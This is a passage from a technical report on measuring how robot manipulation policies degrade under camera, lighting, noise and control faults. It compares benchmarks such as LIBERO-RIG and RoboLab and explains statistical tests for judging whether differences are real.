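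LIBERO-RIG has enough data to show how common reversals are. Cui and colleagues compiled 304 series of five success rates, one for each combination of model, task suite and axis, excluding the control rate. The success rate never rose from one level to the next in 222 series (73%), and in 193 of those it fell at every step. The team also calculated the rank correlation between severity and success, which is −1 if success falls at every step. It averaged −0.905 over the 292 series in which success varied, and was negative in 287 of them.

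Most of the other series fall overall but rise at one step. On LIBERO-Spatial, as the camera moved further away, π0 scored 93.4%, 85.2%, 65.0%, 43.8% and then 48.0%. Of the 17 series without a negative correlation, 12 are constant only because NORA and MolmoAct never receive the altered input. The largest gain from level 1 to level 5 among the 17 was 1.2 points, about one standard error, so the data contain no good example of a harsher level helping a policy.

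A reversal, where performance improves at a higher shift level, should stay in the published curve. It may be real or come from a software fault, and smoothing would hide it in either case. Evaluators can first count how many episodes account for the reversal, then check whether it comes from one task. If it matters to a decision, they can rerun the two levels with new starting states. Tolerance is a cautious measure when there is a reversal, because a policy that fails at level 3 and passes again at level 4 still gets a tolerance of level 2.

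### Floor and ceiling effects

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a loss is hard to measure near either end. Wang and colleagues considered two more policies but left them out, because one succeeded in only 1 of 40 nominal episodes and the other in 2 of 40. Both would have looked robust because their success rates could barely fall. Leaving them out means the results cover only one policy, on tasks it already does fairly well.

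A floor also hides differences between conditions. GR00T N1.5 scored zero at the strongest blur, so an even stronger blur couldn't have lowered the result. At level 5 of LIBERO-RIG, four axes average between 27.9% and 33.1%, and Cui and colleagues attribute the narrow range to floor effects. Comparisons between axes or policies are more informative at levels where success is still well above zero.

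Partial credit can show how performance degrades even among episodes that all count as failures. Wang and colleagues split each task into two or three milestones, such as "pan in sink", "sponge in sink" and "water on". In episodes that succeeded under nominal conditions but failed under blur, the robot completed on average 36% of the milestones at blur level 1, 22% at level 2 and none at level 3.

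Milestones can also reveal a difference between two conditions with the same loss. The second camera level and the first blur level both lower performance by 18.8 points. With the camera turned, 4 of the 21 new failures (19%) occurred before the first milestone, compared with 8 of 22 (36%) with blur. These counts are small, so the difference is at most a hint that blur stops the robot earlier.

A policy can lose precision or speed while its success rate stays near 100%. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues placed objects at random within 10, 20 or 30 cm of their usual positions. The success rate of π0.5 was 95.0%, 95.0% and 62.5%, respectively. Its average task time rose from 16.2 seconds at 10 cm to 19.7 seconds at 20 cm. The times varied by about 10 seconds from episode to episode, so the slowdown may be chance, but a success rate near 100% can't show this kind of early sign. The canteen company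 should record times and include at least one task that is difficult for the robot even under nominal conditions.

### Sampling the condition instead of fixing levels

Testing at fixed levels leaves gaps, and a policy's limit usually falls in one of them. The alternative is to draw a new value at random for each episode and then estimate which values go with success. Yang and colleagues did this for camera positions in RoboLab, using two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

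Their method has four steps:

1. Move the scene camera or the wrist camera to a random position and angle, run the episode, and record whether it succeeds.
2. Convert each camera's change into a single displacement, d = distance moved in metres + angle turned in radians. A camera that moves 5 cm and turns 10 degrees has d = 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22.
3. Train a neural network on the episodes to estimate how the displacements are distributed, given that the episode succeeded. A correction makes up for displacements that came up more often than others in the random draws.
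4. Draw 5,000 values from this distribution. If they cluster near zero, the policy mostly succeeds when the camera is close to its usual place. If they spread widely, its position matters less.

For all the policies, the values clustered near zero for the wrist camera and spread more widely for the scene camera. The success rates fit this pattern in most cases. For example, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of episodes with the scene camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved.

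The method depends on how evaluators weigh distance against angle. In this formula, one degree counts as much as 1.7 cm, and there is no particular reason why it should do equal harm. It also can't show how often a policy succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

p(d | success) = s(d) · p(d) / S,

where s(d) is the success rate at displacement d, p(d) is how often that displacement occurs, and S is the overall success rate. If every displacement is equally common, the estimated distribution has the same shape as the degradation curve, but its height is lost. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time at every displacement and one that succeeds 10% of the time at every displacement both give a flat line. Multiplying by S and dividing by p(d) restores the height.

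The sample was small as well. If each policy had ten episodes on each task, π0's success rate of 10% with the wrist camera moved comes from two successes. Drawing 5,000 values from the fitted distribution adds no information. Yang and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera matters more than the scene camera, but they don't state how far a camera can move before the loss of performance is too large to tolerate.

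A simpler way to get a distance is to fit a logistic curve to the individual successes and failures:

s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·d)).

Success then falls to 80% at d = (a − ln 4) / b. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time with the camera in place (a = 2.94) and b is 0.2 per degree, it reaches 80% at about 7.8 degrees. Every episode contributes to the estimate, whatever its value of d. However, the formula assumes a smooth decline, so it would misrepresent a flat curve that ends in a sudden collapse. It also assumes that less change is always better. That assumption fails for object position in RoboLab if d is the distance from the robot, because success peaked with objects about half a metre away.

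Fixed levels are better for comparing policies and finding unexpected shapes in the curve, while random sampling is better for estimating a limit. Random sampling is also better for predicting success on site if the company draws each value as often as it occurs there.

### What to publish

For each axis, evaluators should publish at least the following:

- the nominal success rate and the rate at every level, with the number of episodes and the physical size of each change;
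- the degradation and the retention ratio, side by side;
- the worst level;
- the tolerance, with a pass mark chosen before the trials;
- for paired episodes, how many changed from success to failure and how many from failure to success.

An average over levels or axes can go alongside these if its weights are stated. Here is most of such a record for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial with a twisted scene camera, at 500 episodes per level.

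| Camera twist | Success | Degradation | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.0% | | |
| 2° | 97.4% | −0.4 points | 100.4% |
| 5° | 93.0% | 4.0 points | 95.9% |
| 10° | 72.6% | 24.4 points | 74.8% |
| 15° | 58.0% | 39.0 points | 59.8% |
| 25° | 33.2% | 63.8 points | 34.2% |

The worst level is 25 degrees, and the tolerance is 5 degrees under either pass mark from LIBERO-RIG. If the canteen's cleaners never knock the camera by more than 5 degrees, the company can expect a loss of about 4 points. But the loss is six times as large at 10 degrees, so a sturdier mount would be a cheap precaution.

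## Deciding which differences are real

With the scene camera twisted by 5 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT completed 20 fewer of its 500 LIBERO-Spatial episodes than under nominal conditions, a loss of 4 percentage points. The reliability of that figure depends on how the additional failures were spread across the ten tasks. The policy may have failed two more episodes on each task, or 20 more on a single task, perhaps because the twist hid one bowl. If one task accounted for the whole loss, a different set of ten tasks might have shown no loss or a much larger one.

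### Resampling whole tasks

Episodes of the same task share objects, layout and instruction, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A confidence interval that treats them as independent is therefore too narrow.

Cui and colleagues resample tasks instead of episodes, a method called a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw ten tasks at random from the suite's ten, allowing repeats. One draw might contain task 3 twice and leave out task 8.
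2. Keep all 50 episodes of each drawn task together, and count them twice if the task came up twice.
3. Recalculate the success rate, or the loss, from the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

If one task accounts for all 20 failures, about a third of the draws leave it out and give a loss of zero, while others include it three times and give a loss of 12 points. The interval runs from 0 to 12 points. If each task instead accounts for two failures, every draw gives a loss of 4 points. The formula for independent episodes gives an interval of 1.3 to 6.7 points in both cases.

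The uncertainty in LIBERO-RIG's main results depends heavily on how the interval is calculated. At level 3, the eight models succeeded in 76.7% of 168,000 episodes. Cui and colleagues calculate an interval of 76.5% to 76.9% when they treat the episodes as independent, and 74.2% to 78.9% when they resample tasks. The second interval is about twelve times as wide. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent episodes, the 168,000 episodes give about the same precision as 1,200 independent ones.

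Ten tasks per suite are few for this method, and Cui and colleagues haven't checked how often their intervals would contain the true value. For a plain average over ten tasks, the standard small-sample interval, which uses the t distribution, is about 22% wider than the bootstrap interval, so any result that only just passes is doubtful. Adding tasks would help far more than running more episodes of the same ten.

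The unit to resample depends on what the claim has to cover. The canteen robot has only one task, so the company should resample the 60 starting arrangements, using the same draw for both conditions. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) resamples matched episodes in this way. The resulting interval covers new arrangements of the bowl and plate, but not new tasks. If the robot clears a whole tray without a reset, a bowl it drops early can get in its way later. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial jobs done without resets, recommends treating the whole run as the unit in such cases, or allowing for the dependence between jobs another way.

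A large effect should remain significant whether the analysis resamples episodes or tasks. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran π0.5 on 200 paired episodes for each combination of camera angle and computing delay. A delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of episodes with a safety violation by 3.5 points with the camera in its usual place, and by 37 points with the camera moved 60 degrees around the workspace. The difference between the two increases was 33.5 points, with an interval of 25 to 43 when they resampled episodes. It was positive in all ten tasks and remained significant when they resampled tasks.

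### Comparing policies on the same tasks

Success rates can vary more between tasks than between policies. If two policies run the same tasks, evaluators can subtract one policy's success rate from the other's on each task, which removes the difficulty common to both.

| Task | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate | 90% | 60% | +30 |
| Put mug on shelf | 80% | 60% | +20 |
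| Open drawer | 70% | 56% | +14 |
| Put lid on pot | 96% | 86% | +10 |
| Put spoon in cup | 40% | 34% | +6 |
| Put book in rack | 60% | 62% | −2 |

Policy A leads by 13 points on average. The standard error of that lead is 4.6 points because the policies ran the same tasks. If they had run two unrelated sets of tasks with these success rates, it would be 10.8 points.

A *sign-flip test* shows how easily chance could produce such a lead:

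1. Assume that the policies are interchangeable, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign.
2. Add up the actual differences, which gives 78.
3. Go through all 2⁶ = 64 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the six numbers. The total is 82 if every sign is plus and 78 if only the 2 is negative. The reversed patterns give −82 and −78. No other pattern is as extreme.
4. Divide the 4 extreme patterns by 64. The p-value is 0.0625.

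The p-value for A's lead is just above the customary limit of 0.05. If A had also won the last task, only two patterns would be as extreme, and the p-value would be 0.031. With five tasks, the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the lead.

Wang and colleagues had only four tasks in RoboCasa-Shift, so a test across tasks cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even for the strongest blur, which reduced success to zero on all four. They resample pairs of episodes instead. Under blur, 59 successes became failures and no failure became a success. This clearly shows that blur affects those four tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about other household tasks.

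For a single task, such as the canteen's, evaluators can use an exact McNemar test, which considers only the pairs of episodes whose outcome changed. At the third light level in RoboCasa-Shift, 18 pairs changed, ten of them for the worse. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 81% of the time, so these pairs give no evidence of a loss.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) points out that two success rates alone are often not enough to determine whether a difference is significant. Suppose one policy succeeds in 180 of 200 episodes and another in 190 of the same 200. If the second policy succeeded wherever the first did, it gained ten successes and lost none, which gives a p-value of 0.002. If the two policies never failed on the same episode, the second gained 20 successes and lost ten, which gives a p-value of 0.10. Evaluators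 should therefore publish the outcome of every episode.

Pairs can also be lost during an evaluation. *ChunkTrust* (2026) tests a method for deciding how many planned actions a robot carries out before it takes a new observation. Some simulated scenes failed to load and were replaced, so only 62 of the 100 combinations of task and setting kept exact pairs. The paper reports a gain of 6.8 points across all 50 tasks (interval 3.8 to 10.0, from resampling tasks) and a gain of 7.6 points across the exact pairs. Reporting both is better than treating all the episodes as paired.

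Whether a statistical test can distinguish two conditions depends on how consistent the difference between them is, as well as how large. Cui and colleagues compared the eleven axes of LIBERO-RIG using 32 blocks, each one model on one suite. At level 3, results with a twisted camera and with a changed control rate differed by 19 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its direction varied by model. Cosmos Policy averaged 87.5% with the twisted camera and 56.0% at the changed rate, while NORA averaged 12.6% and 78.8%. Results with errors in command strength and with noise in the reported position differed by only 2.3 points, but this difference was significant because it was so consistent across blocks.

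Before comparing pairs of axes, Cui and colleagues used a *permutation test* to check whether the axes differed at all. They shuffled the axis labels within each block 10,000 times and recalculated the average for each axis after each shuffle. The shuffled averages were never as spread out as the averages under the real labels, so the p-value is 1/10,001.

### What many comparisons do to a leaderboard

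At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test gives a false alarm about one time in 20 when there is no difference. LIBERO-MOR has seven policies, 22 perturbations and three levels, which makes 462 possible losses to test. Even if none were real, about 23 would appear significant. Liu and Thapa Magar tested twelve interactions without correcting for multiple comparisons. Six were significantly positive, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the two researchers sensibly treat a small negative value elsewhere as probably due to chance.

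Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at no more than 5%. Evaluators sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass, but the third fails, although it would have passed the uncorrected limit of 0.05. The eleven axes of LIBERO-RIG form 55 pairs, and 35 of them still differ after this correction.

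The correction makes real differences much harder to detect when there are few tasks. A sign-flip test on ten tasks has 1,024 patterns, so its smallest p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With more than 25 comparisons, Holm's first limit falls below that value, and no result can be significant. The nine policies on LIBERO-10 form 36 pairs, so testing every pair would show no significant differences even if one policy won every task. Cui and colleagues test only the top policy against the other eight. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance is usually better than testing every pair.

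They also measure how stable the ranking is by ranking all the policies on the same drawn tasks in each bootstrap draw and counting how often each policy comes first. At level 3, π0.5 has the highest score on all four suites. It comes first in at least 99% of draws on three of them, but in only 65% on LIBERO-10, where it averages 82.5%, compared with 81.1% for Cosmos Policy and 80.7% for OFT-Plus. After Holm's correction, the tests on LIBERO-10 find no significant difference between π0.5 and five of its rivals, including X-VLA, which is 11.5 points behind. A leaderboard for LIBERO-10 should therefore list six possible leaders.

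The 65% shows how much the ranking depends on which of these ten tasks are included, not the probability that π0.5 is the best policy. A high figure doesn't guarantee a statistically significant lead. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 came first in 99% of draws, but its lead over Cosmos Policy had a corrected p-value of 0.062. The calculation must use the same draw for every policy. When Cui and colleagues drew tasks separately for each policy, the 99% fell to 83% because some policies got easier tasks than others.

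### Showing that a change does little harm

Suppose the canteen robot succeeds in 54 of 60 nominal trials and 51 of 60 trials with wet bowls. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 7 percentage points to a loss of 17, so wet bowls could still lower the success rate substantially.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous instructions for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, compares two versions of the test software on one model. The model acted unsafely only under the first version in 23 episodes and only under the second in 29 (p = 0.49). The overall counts of unsafe episodes are close, which suggests rough agreement. The p-value adds little, because the true share of disagreements in which the model is unsafe only under the second version could be anywhere from about 41% to 70%.

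To support a claim of harmlessness, evaluators need a *non-inferiority test*, which checks that any loss is smaller than a fixed margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the basic recipe, which the company could apply as follows:

1. Before the trials, choose the largest acceptable loss. If the robot moves 200 bowls a day, a margin of 5 points allows up to ten extra failures a day. The company should base the margin on what the canteen can tolerate, even if a wider one would be easier to meet.
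2. Decide whether to measure the loss in points or as a share of the nominal success rate.
3. Run both conditions from the same starts and calculate a 95% interval for the loss.
4. Accept the claim only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the loss is too large. If the interval contains the margin, the result is undecided.

If a policy's true success rate is 90% in both conditions, about 565 independent episodes per condition are needed for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than 5 percentage points.

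Cui and colleagues set a margin of 5% of nominal performance, so the retention ratio must stay above 0.95. At level 1 the ratio is 0.981 (interval 0.978 to 0.984), so the level passes. The interval also excludes 1, so the loss is real but small. At level 2 the ratio is 0.907 (interval 0.896 to 0.916). The whole interval is below 0.95, so the loss exceeds the margin. Cui and colleagues say that level 2 also falls below a 10% margin, but the interval contains 0.90, so that result is undecided.

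The interval for the ratio at level 1 is narrow because the two rates are paired. Each draw uses the same tasks for both rates, so a draw with easy tasks raises both and barely changes their ratio. If the rates were independent, the interval for the ratio would be about eight times as wide. The separate intervals for the nominal rate (91.3% to 94.8%) and the level 1 rate (89.7% to 92.9%) overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference, because those intervals do not account for the pairing.

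Passing the test shows only that the average loss is small. The level 1 result combines eight models and eleven axes. For one model and axis, X-VLA on LIBERO-Object with the scene camera moved, success fell from 97.8% to 37.6%. The company should run the test on its own policy for each change that matters to it.

### How a small nominal sample distorts retention ratios

A retention ratio, s/s₀, contains the errors of both the rate under shift and the nominal rate. If those errors are independent, then approximately

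(error of ratio / ratio)² = (error of s / s)² + (error of s₀ / s₀)².

In LIBERO-MOR, UniVLA's nominal success rate of 79.0% comes from 200 episodes and has a standard error of 2.9 points, or 3.6% of the rate. Its success rate under shift, 39.7%, comes from 13,200 episodes and has a standard error of 1.1% of the rate. The retention ratio therefore has a relative standard error of 3.8%, which makes it 50.2% ± 3.7 points at 95% confidence. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 nominal episodes. AVA-VLA's ratio is 52.3% ± 1.9 points, so the data don't show which policy keeps more of its performance.

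These figures are calculated as if episodes were independent. The intervals would be wider if they reflected differences between tasks, but narrower if they reflected that both rates come from the same tasks. Resampling whole tasks would account for both effects. Chen and colleagues leave such estimates to future work.

Because the ratios for all 66 combinations of perturbation and level use the nominal success rate from the same 200 episodes, averaging them doesn't remove the error in that rate. If UniVLA's true nominal rate were 77% instead of 79%, all 66 of its ratios would be about 2.5% too low. This error doesn't change the order of the perturbations for a single policy, because every ratio has the same denominator, but it does affect comparisons between policies, because each policy's nominal rate has its own error.

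Running each of the 40 tasks from all 50 of LIBERO's starting states would give 2,000 nominal episodes per policy. This would add only about 13% to the total number of episodes and, again assuming independence, cut the uncertainty in UniVLA's ratio from 3.7 points to 1.6.

### Which test for which claim

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This change lowers success on our one task | An exact test on the paired episodes that changed outcome |
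| The loss would also occur on similar tasks | An interval from resampling whole tasks |
| Policy A does better than policy B under this change | A sign-flip test on the differences for each task |
| Some changes do more harm than others | A permutation test, then paired tests with Holm's correction |
| This policy is the best | Corrected tests against every rival, and the share of draws in which it ranks first |
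| This change does little harm | A non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance |
| This policy keeps more of its performance than that one | Intervals for the retention ratios that include the error in the nominal rates |
| The policy is weak at one particular task | At least 100 episodes of that task, as Yang and colleagues recommend |

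## Which shifts cost the most, and why

Moving the scene camera or starting the arm in an unfamiliar pose usually lowers success far more than changing the light or the tablecloth. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on LIBERO-Plus and found this ranking, with large differences between policies.

| Change | Average loss (points) | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 62 | 19 (π0-FAST) and 91 (UniVLA) |
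| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 45 (UniVLA) and 88 (π0) |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 (π0-FAST) and 70 (NORA) |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 (π0-FAST) and 61 (UniVLA) |
| Light | 30 | 6 (an OpenVLA-OFT variant) and 72 (OpenVLA) |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 (an OpenVLA-OFT variant) and 50 (OpenVLA) |
| Background texture | 23 | 3 (an OpenVLA-OFT variant) and 65 (WorldVLA) |

In real-robot trials, Zhang and colleagues also found that a new starting pose and a new camera position caused the largest losses. The sizes of the changes differ between the two studies, so the agreement is only rough.

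LIBERO-RIG adds faults in the robot itself. The next table gives the success rates that Cui and colleagues measured at the middle severity level, for all eight models that ran every suite and for π0.5 alone. The rows aren't comparable in size, so the table is better for looking up a particular fault than for ranking the faults.

| Axis | Change at level 3 | Eight models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
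| Scene camera position | 20° around the workspace, 20% nearer or farther | 44.8% | 74.0% |
| Scene camera twist | 10° | 59.6% | 93.4% |
| Robot base | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% | 85.4% |
| Command frame rotated | 10° | 75.2% | 83.7% |
| Scene camera field of view | ±8° | 77.7% | 95.5% |
| Control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| Table height | ±4 cm | 84.6% | 96.9% |
| Gripper pads | ±15% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
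| Wrist camera | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Command strength | ±20% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% | 96.8% |

### Lighting and texture

Yang and colleagues conclude from RoboLab that policies cope well with changes in light. They report 90% to 100% success across shadows, shifts in colour temperature and a 500-fold range of intensity, but their detailed results support this only for π0.5. π0 and π0-FAST, a variant that encodes actions differently, both scored 70% in dim light, and π0 scored 0% in overexposed scenes and in scenes with strong shadows. The tests covered only two simple tasks. No nominal success rate is listed beside these results, so the loss for each policy can't be calculated.

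The same problem affects texture. π0.5 succeeded in 85.0% of episodes with new backgrounds and 87.5% with new table textures, while π0-FAST succeeded in 70.0% and 60.0%. Yang and colleagues report a loss below 5%, but readers would need the nominal success rates to check that.

Most of π0.5's loss under lighting changes in LIBERO-MOR, which seems to contradict RoboLab, is probably part of the unexplained initial drop that the policy shows under every perturbation in LIBERO-MOR. π0.5 kept only 76.8% of its nominal success under changes in brightness, and the same share under changes in shadow, but the size of the lighting change made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues changed the light by 10%, 40% and 75%, and π0.5 scored 74.0%, 75.0% and 74.5%, against 97.0% nominally. If light were the cause, a 75% change should do more harm than a 10% change.

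One possible cause of that drop is the limit of 220 steps per episode, which is short for LIBERO's ten long tasks. If those tasks timed out in the perturbed runs but not in the nominal ones, no policy could score above 75% under any perturbation. That would fit the lighting results well, but not the 93.0% that π0.5 scored with five extra objects on the table, so the cause is unknown. The lighting results are poor evidence that π0.5 is sensitive to light.

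Some policies are sensitive to lighting. UniVLA's success rate fell from 56.0% to 45.0% on LIBERO-MOR as the change in brightness grew, and by 36 points on LIBERO-Plus when the lighting changed.

Fei and colleagues attribute tolerance of lighting changes to the wrist camera. When they replaced the scene camera's images with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes using the wrist camera alone. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero, so the wrist view contains much of what these policies need. Fei and colleagues also argue that the wrist view changes less when the light changes. The black frames don't test that claim, but dimming the images from one camera at a time would test it.

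The wrist camera explains only part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage over the original OpenVLA under lighting changes. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points when the lighting changed, a version of it without the wrist camera lost 27, and OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera either, lost 72. The camera therefore accounts for about 16 of the 61 points between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and other differences between the models must account for the rest. When the background texture changed, the version without the wrist camera did slightly better, losing 3 points instead of 5.

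Training data may explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks. The policies in RoboLab learned from DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations recorded in many places, whereas most LIBERO policies finish their training on scenes with a fixed lamp. Nobody has trained the same policy on both and compared how much performance it loses under the same lighting changes, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

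### Scene cameras and wrist cameras

RoboLab and LIBERO-RIG appear to have opposite results on whether moving the wrist camera or the scene camera reduces performance more. All three policies in RoboLab scored 20 to 40 points lower with the wrist camera moved than with the scene camera moved. In LIBERO-RIG, moving the wrist camera is one of the mildest faults at level 3, while moving the scene camera is the worst.

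Much of this conflict comes from the severity scales. At level 3, Cui and colleagues turn the wrist camera by only 4 degrees but move the scene camera 20 degrees around the workspace. They also report results with both cameras twisted by 15 degrees, which allows a fairer comparison. Five of the policies had these scores, averaged over the four suites:

| Policy | Scene camera twisted 15° | Wrist camera twisted 15° and moved 30 mm |
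|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86% | 19% |
| Cosmos Policy | 71% | 61% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54% | 27% |
| MolmoAct | 4% | 55% |
| X-VLA | 4% | 51% |

The two benchmarks give consistent results for π0.5. Twisting the scene camera barely affects its performance, but it almost stops working when the wrist camera twists by the same angle. The extra 30 mm of movement makes the wrist test somewhat harsher but seems unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points. MolmoAct and X-VLA show the opposite pattern. The canteen company should therefore find out which camera its own policy depends on before deciding which mount to reinforce.

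A likely explanation is that policies rely on the two cameras to different degrees. Fei and colleagues provide some direct evidence. When the scene camera changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, but the version without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. The wrist view can evidently make up for a bad scene view, but it also makes the policy more dependent on the wrist mount.

It is less clear why a small camera movement does so much harm. Fei and colleagues suspect that policies learn where objects usually are instead of learning to find them. When they added distracting objects, five of the models lost little performance, but all the models did much worse when the target moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies reaching for a target's usual position after the target has moved. Such a policy would also miss if the camera moved, because every object would appear in a new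 part of the image. But these observations are about moved objects, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* says that they don't establish memorisation as the cause. In RoboLab, π0.5 still succeeded in 95% of episodes with objects up to 20 cm from their usual positions, so the explanation can't hold equally for all policies.

How much performance a policy loses also depends on how evaluators run it. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues moved the scene camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 15 degrees, which reduced π0.5's score to 31.5%, far below the 86% in LIBERO-RIG. They make every policy carry out ten actions before it receives new images, whereas π0.5 normally carries out five. The longer interval gives errors more time to grow, but the two tests also move the camera differently and may use different versions of π0.5.

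Papers can test different versions of a policy under the same name. Under camera changes, π0 scored 15.8% in LIBERO-Plus and 57.5% in LIBERO-RIG. A difference in test difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 59% in both. π0's success rate under nominal conditions also varies, from 94.2% in LIBERO-Plus to 63.8% on the eight tasks of LIBERO-Pro2.0.

### Inputs a policy may not use

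Noise in the robot's reported hand position barely reduces success in LIBERO-RIG, but in LIBERO-MOR the seven policies keep an average of only 39% of their nominal success. The amount of noise can't explain the difference, and neither can the choice of policies, because both benchmarks tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

| Noise in the reported hand position | Benchmark | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
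| 50 mm and 8° | LIBERO-RIG | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| 10 mm and 5° | LIBERO-MOR | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| 30 mm and 10° | LIBERO-MOR | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 mm and 15° | LIBERO-MOR | 31.0% | 11.5% |

The strongest noise in LIBERO-RIG is larger than the mildest in LIBERO-MOR in both position and angle, yet it reduces performance far less. The unexplained loss in LIBERO-MOR's perturbed runs could account for much of the initial drop, but not for the further decline as the noise increases.

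The remaining possibility is that the noise enters the system at different points. When Chen and colleagues replaced all of π0.5's state readings with zeros, it scored 70.5%, more than twice its score with the strongest noise. A policy that works without state readings shouldn't do so much worse with noisy ones unless the noise also affects something else. If the noise reached the controller, for example, the arm would move to the wrong places. In LIBERO-RIG, 20 mm of noise in the controller's own estimate halved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate. Chen and colleagues describe their noise as a change to the policy's input only, so it is a guess that the noise reaches the controller. They could check by comparing the commands with the arm's actual movements. Alternatively, constant zeros may disrupt the policy less than fluctuating readings.

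In LIBERO-RIG, the policies differ in how much they use the reading:

- NORA and MolmoAct never receive it, so their scores don't change at all.
- π0.5 receives it but hardly responds. With the strongest noise, its first action changed by no more than it does between two runs with the same input.
- X-VLA needs the reading because it outputs target positions for the hand. Its success rate fell by 20 points under the strongest noise, the largest loss of any model.

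A policy can look robust because it ignores the input being tested. This causes no problem while its other inputs are accurate, but a policy that ignores the arm's reported position has nothing to rely on when the cameras fail.

Rewording the written instruction lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points in LIBERO-Plus. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, the model's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they named a different object in the scene as the target, success fell almost to zero, and the robots in the episodes they examined tended to carry out the original task. The model was evidently relying on the scene instead of the text in that suite. But it can't be ignoring the text everywhere, because a single irrelevant clause reduced its success rate to 0.5% in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues haven't identified the cause, but they suggest examining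 how the model processes the longer instruction.

### Faults in carrying out commands

Most policies tolerate an arm that moves a little too far or not far enough. With commands 50% too strong or too weak, π0.5 still succeeded in 83.3% of episodes, though Cosmos Policy fell to 61.8% and MolmoAct to 55.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that these errors don't build up because each relative movement starts from the arm's actual position, but they haven't tested this separately.

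A slow control rate does far more harm. They traced the problem to *overshoot*, in which the arm moves further than the policy intended:

1. At the normal 20 commands a second, each command acts for 50 milliseconds before the next one replaces it. In that time, the arm covers about 17% of the distance requested. Policies learn to compensate by asking for much larger movements than they need, often close to the limit of 5 cm.
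2. At 5 commands a second, each command acts for 200 milliseconds, and the arm covers about 64% of the distance. A request for 5 cm now moves the hand 3.2 cm instead of 0.85 cm.
3. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight commands from each set of camera images. At the normal rate, it receives new images after 0.4 seconds. At the slow rate, it has to wait 1.6 seconds, and the overshoot from all eight commands builds up before it can respond.

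Cui and colleagues replayed one such sequence of eight commands at both rates. The hand travelled 4.8 cm at the normal rate and 17.4 cm at the slow one. This is one sequence from one episode, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the overshoot usually is.

They also ran two experiments to separate the effect of overshooting without new images from that of having too few steps to finish. One gave the policy four times as long, and the other kept the time limit but supplied new images at roughly the usual interval. The table gives success at 5 commands a second as a share of each policy's nominal rate.

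| Policy | No remedy | Four times as long | New images at the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10% | 21% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 50% | 80% | 89% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the long wait for new images is clearly the main problem. For π0.5, which normally receives new images after five commands instead of eight, extra time helps almost as much as shortening that wait. These experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than anything available for cameras or lighting, because Cui and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the success rate recovered. They also suggest that a company that has to run its controller slowly can reduce the loss by having the policy carry out fewer commands between images.

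Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA do worst when the control rate changes. Both predict video along with their actions, and Cui and colleagues suspect that training on video with a fixed frame rate ties a policy to one speed. This is only a hypothesis, since it is based on just two such models.

Late commands cause a similar problem. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 scored 72.5%, 63.5% and 35.0% when its commands arrived 1, 3 and 5 steps late. When the robot lost 5%, 10% and 20% of its commands, the policy scored 73.5%, 76.5% and 72.5%. All seven models did better with lost commands than with late ones. This may be because a lost command only makes the arm pause briefly, and the next images show where it stopped. A delay makes every correction late, so the arm keeps moving after it should have stopped.

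### Mass and friction

Changes in the mass and friction of objects appear to do little harm in LIBERO-MOR. π0.5 scored 66.5%, 70.5% and 71.0% as the range of the random factors widened, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 60.0%, 60.5% and 63.0%. Neither policy's score fell, so something other than the perturbation may again explain why both scored below their nominal rates.

This is weak evidence that a slippery bowl is harmless, because the average also includes objects with more friction than usual. Chen and colleagues could separate the effects of low and high friction without new trials by plotting success against the friction factor in each episode.

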